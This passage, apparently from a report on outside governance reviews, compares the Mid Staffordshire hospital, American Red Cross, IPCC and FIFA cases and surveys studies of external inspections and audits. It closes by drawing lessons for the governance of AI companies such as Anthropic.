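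Monitor's directors questioned the hospital's directors on December 5. Of the 46 questions recorded in the minutes, 23 were about finance, 15 about governance and eight about the quality of care. When someone asked how the hospital would protect quality while cutting costs, its nursing director replied that quality "is what drives our business". Nobody followed up on that answer, although Monitor's directors pressed their questions about finance until they got real answers.

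They also missed information that others already had. The Healthcare Commission, which regulated the quality of care, had been sending the hospital warnings about deaths. The Royal College of Surgeons had described the hospital's surgical division as dysfunctional in a report. The hospital didn't tell Monitor about the warnings or the report. One of the Commission's managers had invited Monitor's lead assessor to call her about the hospital, but he apparently never did. On January 28 the Commission told the hospital that it was opening an investigation. Two days later Monitor's board, unaware of the investigation, approved the application.

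Monitor's chairman, William Moyes, had foreseen this danger in 2005, writing that the two regulators "would both look pretty silly" if it happened. In 2006 they signed an agreement to share information, but Monitor never required its assessments to include a call to the Commission.

Francis traced the failure to Monitor's assumptions that good finances and proper committees were signs that patients would be well cared for, and that a written action plan was a sign that the hospital would fix a problem. Accountants independently checked the finances, but nobody independently checked the care. Moyes told the inquiry that having experts verify every aspect of every hospital would have been hugely expensive. He was probably right, but a telephone call would have been enough in this case.

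The prospect of approval also seems to have done harm. Francis concluded that the hospital's board had neglected care partly because it was focused on meeting targets, balancing its budget and becoming a foundation trust. When passing a review brings a large reward, people can end up improving what the reviewers measure at the expense of everything else.

Persistent complaints from patients and their families did most to expose the truth. Monitor's *The Case for Appointing a Trust Special Administrator* records that the regulator found the trust in significant breach of its terms in March 2009. According to Monitor's *Mid Staffs*, Monitor then asked its internal auditors, KPMG, to review Monitor's own methods, and accepted all 14 of their recommendations. KPMG was an odd choice because it had also been the hospital's external auditor, and in October 2007 had told Monitor's assessors that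 the hospital was ready.

### The American Red Cross

The American Red Cross had a board of 50 when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Critics attacked its response, and Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the committee that oversees charities' tax status, pressed the organization to change how it was run. In February 2006 the board ordered a review of its own governance.

Seven unpaid outside experts advised a committee of the American Red Cross board. Their lawyers interviewed more than 130 people, including former directors, employees and congressional staff. The experts and some of the directors then worked out the recommendations together, according to the Red Cross's *Governance for the 21st Century* (2006). Gibson Dunn (2006) noted that the same law firm advised both sides. The review was less independent than the one in Australia because the experts could only advise and the board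 decided what to publish.

The reviewers wanted a much smaller board that would set strategy and supervise managers instead of running things itself. They also wanted all its members to have the same status. At the time, local chapters elected 30 members, the board chose 12, and the president of the United States appointed eight.

The board unanimously approved every recommendation in October 2006. The unanimity is less impressive because directors had helped to write the recommendations, but boards rarely vote to remove more than half of their own seats. Members had time to adjust, since the board was to shrink to between 12 and 25 members by March 2009 and, three years later, to no more than 20. *Pulling Back the Reins* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2006) reported that some critics thought this was too slow.

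The American Red Cross board could not make the main changes alone, because Congress had set the board's size in the charity's charter. *The Charter of the American National Red Cross* (Kosar, 2007) describes a Senate bill that incorporated many of the review's recommendations. President Bush signed the new law on May 11, 2007. Most of the presidential appointees moved to an advisory council, and an independent ombudsman's office opened that October to hear complaints from staff, volunteers and the public.

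The review made lasting changes to the Red Cross's governance structure, but there is much less evidence that disaster relief improved. In 2014 ProPublica and NPR reported serious failures in the charity's response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012, including the use of emergency vehicles for publicity. The Red Cross disputed their account. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office found that no federal body regularly evaluated the charity's disaster work. Without such evaluations, nobody could say with confidence whether cutting the board from 50 members to 20 had helped disaster victims.

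### The UN climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. It wrongly stated in its 2007 report that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and it handled the resulting criticism badly. In March 2010 the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review how the panel worked.

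Pachauri asked for a review of his own organization, the IPCC, but did not choose the reviewers. The academies nominated candidates, and the InterAcademy Council appointed twelve, led by Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University. A $950,000 contract with the UN Environment Programme, one of the two bodies that founded the IPCC in 1988, funded the review. The parties signed it before the Council appointed the committee, so the Programme could not adjust the sum according to the findings. Twelve other experts criticized the committee's draft, according to the Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010).

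The committee examined the panel's procedures, not its scientific conclusions. Shapiro wrote that the IPCC's management had barely changed in two decades, which made it "less agile and responsive than it needs to be". The panel's member governments meet only occasionally, and no smaller group could act for them between meetings. The committee recommended an executive committee that included people from outside climate science. It also called for a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC lacked even though critics had attacked Pachauri's work as an adviser to companies.

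The chair of the IPCC could serve two six-year terms. The InterAcademy Council called this "too long" in its press release, according to *InterAcademy Council Assesses U.N. IPCC in New Report* (2010), and its committee proposed a single term.

The reviewers could only advise and publish, yet the IPCC acted quickly on some of their proposals. By the end of November 2010 it was changing how it described uncertainty, how it used research that had not been peer reviewed, and how it dealt with the public. It gave the proposals about management to committees, which were to report in May 2011, according to the InterAcademy Council's *2010 Annual Report of the IAC Executive Director* (2010).

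The IPCC accepted most of the review's advice on how to write reports but weakened its advice on who should hold power. In May 2011 its member governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and set up an executive committee, but they filled the committee with the panel's own leaders and gave outsiders no seats. They made one term the norm for senior posts but allowed exceptions, and Pachauri, already in his second term, stayed until he resigned in 2015. His successor served one term.

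Its next major assessment, in 2013 and 2014, caused no scandal like the one over the glaciers. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the reforms improved accuracy, because authors also knew that critics were reading the reports more closely. Nobody appears to have compared error rates before and after the reforms.

### FIFA

FIFA governs world football, and more than 200 national associations elect its president. In 2011 they re-elected Sepp Blatter unopposed, days after his only rival withdrew amid bribery allegations. Blatter promised reform, and FIFA hired Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor and corruption expert. That November, Pieth became chair of a new Independent Governance Committee.

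The anti-corruption group Transparency International refused to take part, objecting that FIFA was paying Pieth and that the committee would not investigate past scandals. The committee could publish its advice, but FIFA's executive committee and its congress of national associations decided what to do with it.

FIFA accepted the proposals for new oversight bodies. In 2012 it divided its ethics committee into one chamber to investigate and another to judge, each with a chair from outside football. It also gave its audit committee an independent chair and more responsibilities.

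FIFA refused most of the committee's proposals that would have directly limited its leaders. The committee wanted outsiders on FIFA's executive committee, independent integrity checks on candidates for senior posts, and publication of top officials' pay. FIFA accepted none of these at the time. Its congress postponed a decision on term limits in 2013 and voted against them in 2014. Alexandra Wrage, the founder of the anti-bribery group TRACE, resigned from the committee in frustration in April 2013, and the committee finished its work at the end of that year.

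The new watchdogs soon met resistance. Michael Garcia, a former American prosecutor, investigated how FIFA had awarded the 2018 and 2022 World Cups. In November 2014, the head of the judging chamber published only a summary of Garcia's report. Garcia said the summary misrepresented his findings, and he resigned the next month.

On May 27, 2015, Swiss police arrested seven football officials at a Zurich hotel, and American prosecutors announced charges against 14 people. Two days later, FIFA's member associations re-elected Sepp Blatter as president, but within a week he said he would step down. FIFA's ethics committee banned him that December over a payment to Michel Platini, the head of European football. Swiss courts later acquitted both men of criminal charges over it. In February 2016 the associations voted to limit presidents to 12 years in office, introduce independent integrity checks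 and publish top officials' pay.

Prosecutors had achieved in nine months what two years of advice had not. The advice was still useful, because FIFA already had detailed proposals when it needed them. But some of the gains did not last. In May 2016 FIFA's congress gave its ruling council temporary power to dismiss members of the watchdog committees, and the audit chair, Domenico Scala, resigned in protest. A year later the council replaced the heads of both ethics chambers. The outgoing heads said they had hundreds of cases open.

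### The five reviews compared

| Review | Who ordered it | Power behind it | Recommendations adopted | Conduct changed | Outcomes improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | The regulator | Extra capital charge and a binding promise | All | Yes, according to the reviewer and the regulator | Plausible, but other causes were at work |
| Mid Staffordshire | The hospital applied, as the law required | Approval or refusal | Monitor approved it and asked for better infection control | Little until another regulator investigated | No |
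| American Red Cross | Its own board | Advice, with pressure from Congress | All | The board became smaller | Unknown |
| IPCC | The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair | Advice and publication | Most on procedure, fewer on leadership | Yes, on procedure and conflicts | Unknown |
| FIFA | FIFA | Advice and publication | New watchdogs, but few limits on leaders before 2016 | Partly, then FIFA replaced the watchdogs' leaders | Unclear |

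Of the five reviews, only the Commonwealth Bank inquiry has strong public evidence that conduct changed across the whole institution, and none has good evidence that outcomes improved. In the Red Cross and IPCC cases, this is mostly because nobody measured outcomes. A reviewer could help by choosing a few measures, such as the number of complaints that go unanswered for a month, before making any recommendations, and by asking somebody else to publish the results each year.

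### Larger studies

No study appears to have randomly assigned outside governance reviews to some institutions and compared them with the rest. The closest evidence comes from research on related kinds of outside pressure.

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, used to pick companies with poor results and press them to change their governance. In a 1996 *Journal of Finance* article, Michael Smith studied 51 companies it targeted between 1987 and 1993. Of those targeted after 1988, 72% adopted its proposals or made enough changes to reach a settlement. Share prices rose at companies that settled and fell at those that did not, but Smith found no statistically significant change in operating performance. With only 51 companies, he could easily have missed a moderate improvement. CalPERS was also not a neutral reviewer, since it chose its targets and, as an investor, wanted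 higher returns.

In a 2016 systematic review for the Cochrane Collaboration, Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey looked for the effects of outside inspections in health care and found only two studies that met their criteria. One was a randomized trial in 20 South African public hospitals. Inspectors assessed some of the hospitals against a set of standards and helped them prepare. Those hospitals' average compliance rose from 48% to 78%, while the others stayed at 43%. But across eight measures of the quality of care, the median improvement was only 2.4 percentage points.

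The other study tested whether infection-control inspections had reduced MRSA, a dangerous bacterial infection, in every acute hospital trust in England. It found no clear effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the inspections had prevented many infections or none.

Both studies examined inspections of whole hospitals, not reviews of who controls the board. The South African result is still a useful warning, because a reviewer who measured only compliance would have reported a great success.

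Audits with legal consequences have a somewhat better record. Since 2003 Brazil has used a public lottery to choose towns where federal auditors check how officials spent national funds. In a 2018 article for the *Journal of Political Economy*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that corruption was 8% lower in previously audited towns than in towns facing their first audit. They attributed most of the difference to officials' fear of legal action, which an audit made more likely. These auditors looked for stolen money, which is easier to define than a badly designed board. But the results, like those from Gujarat, suggest that reports have more effect when people expect somebody with power to act on them.

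### What the more successful reviews had in common

The Commonwealth Bank inquiry differed from the others mainly in what happened afterwards. The bank faced a penalty until a public official, using evidence from a separate reviewer, decided that it had changed. FIFA, by contrast, judged its own progress and could replace its critics. Outside bodies also intervened in two other cases. The Alan Turing Institute's founders changed its constitution when a funder made money conditional on the change, and Maryland's legislature passed a law to support the commissioner who had blocked CareFirst's sale.

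Reviewers also needed to see how people behaved. The panel in Australia surveyed staff and traced particular failures through the bank, so it could tell that respectable rules were not working. Monitor heard that staff in Stafford were discontented but did not read the staff survey. An AI company's reviewer could make the same mistake by checking that a safety committee exists without asking its members when they last changed a decision.

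Institutions resisted most when a recommendation threatened the power of people who could vote on it. FIFA's officials rejected term limits, and the IPCC's governments kept outsiders off the executive committee. The Red Cross's directors were the exception. They accepted such a recommendation, though they were under pressure from Congress and had several years to leave. A reviewer should expect this resistance and try to settle in advance who will decide on recommendations that would remove current leaders from their seats.

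Five cases can suggest such explanations but can't establish them. These five are famous, and four of the reviews followed a scandal, when an institution is often at its worst and likely to improve anyway. Suppose that half of all institutions in trouble would recover within a few years without any review. Even if reviews were useless, the chance of seeing a recovery in at least three of five cases would be

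(10 + 5 + 1) / 32 = 1/2

Of the 32 equally likely combinations of outcomes for the five institutions, exactly three institutions recover in 10, four in 5 and all five in 1. At least three would therefore recover half the time, so success in three cases would be almost no evidence that the reviews worked. Success in all five would be more persuasive, but only if whoever chose the cases did not know how they ended.

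The comparison with AI companies is weaker still, because none of these institutions had an individual founder in control. Clara Barton, who founded the American Red Cross, left it in 1904. The Australian government founded Commonwealth Bank but sold its last shares in 1996. Government ministers were ultimately responsible for both the hospital and its regulator, and two UN agencies founded the IPCC. Blatter came closest to being a dominant founder after 13 years as FIFA's president, but he had not created FIFA, and the national associations could have voted him out.

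A founder with a permanent majority of the votes can resist a recommendation for longer than any of these leaders, but can also accept one much faster. The Red Cross needed an act of Congress to shrink its board, whereas Anthropic's seven founders could agree among themselves to give up their control share. If they refused, no official could impose a financial cost on the company for each year of delay, as APRA did with Commonwealth Bank.
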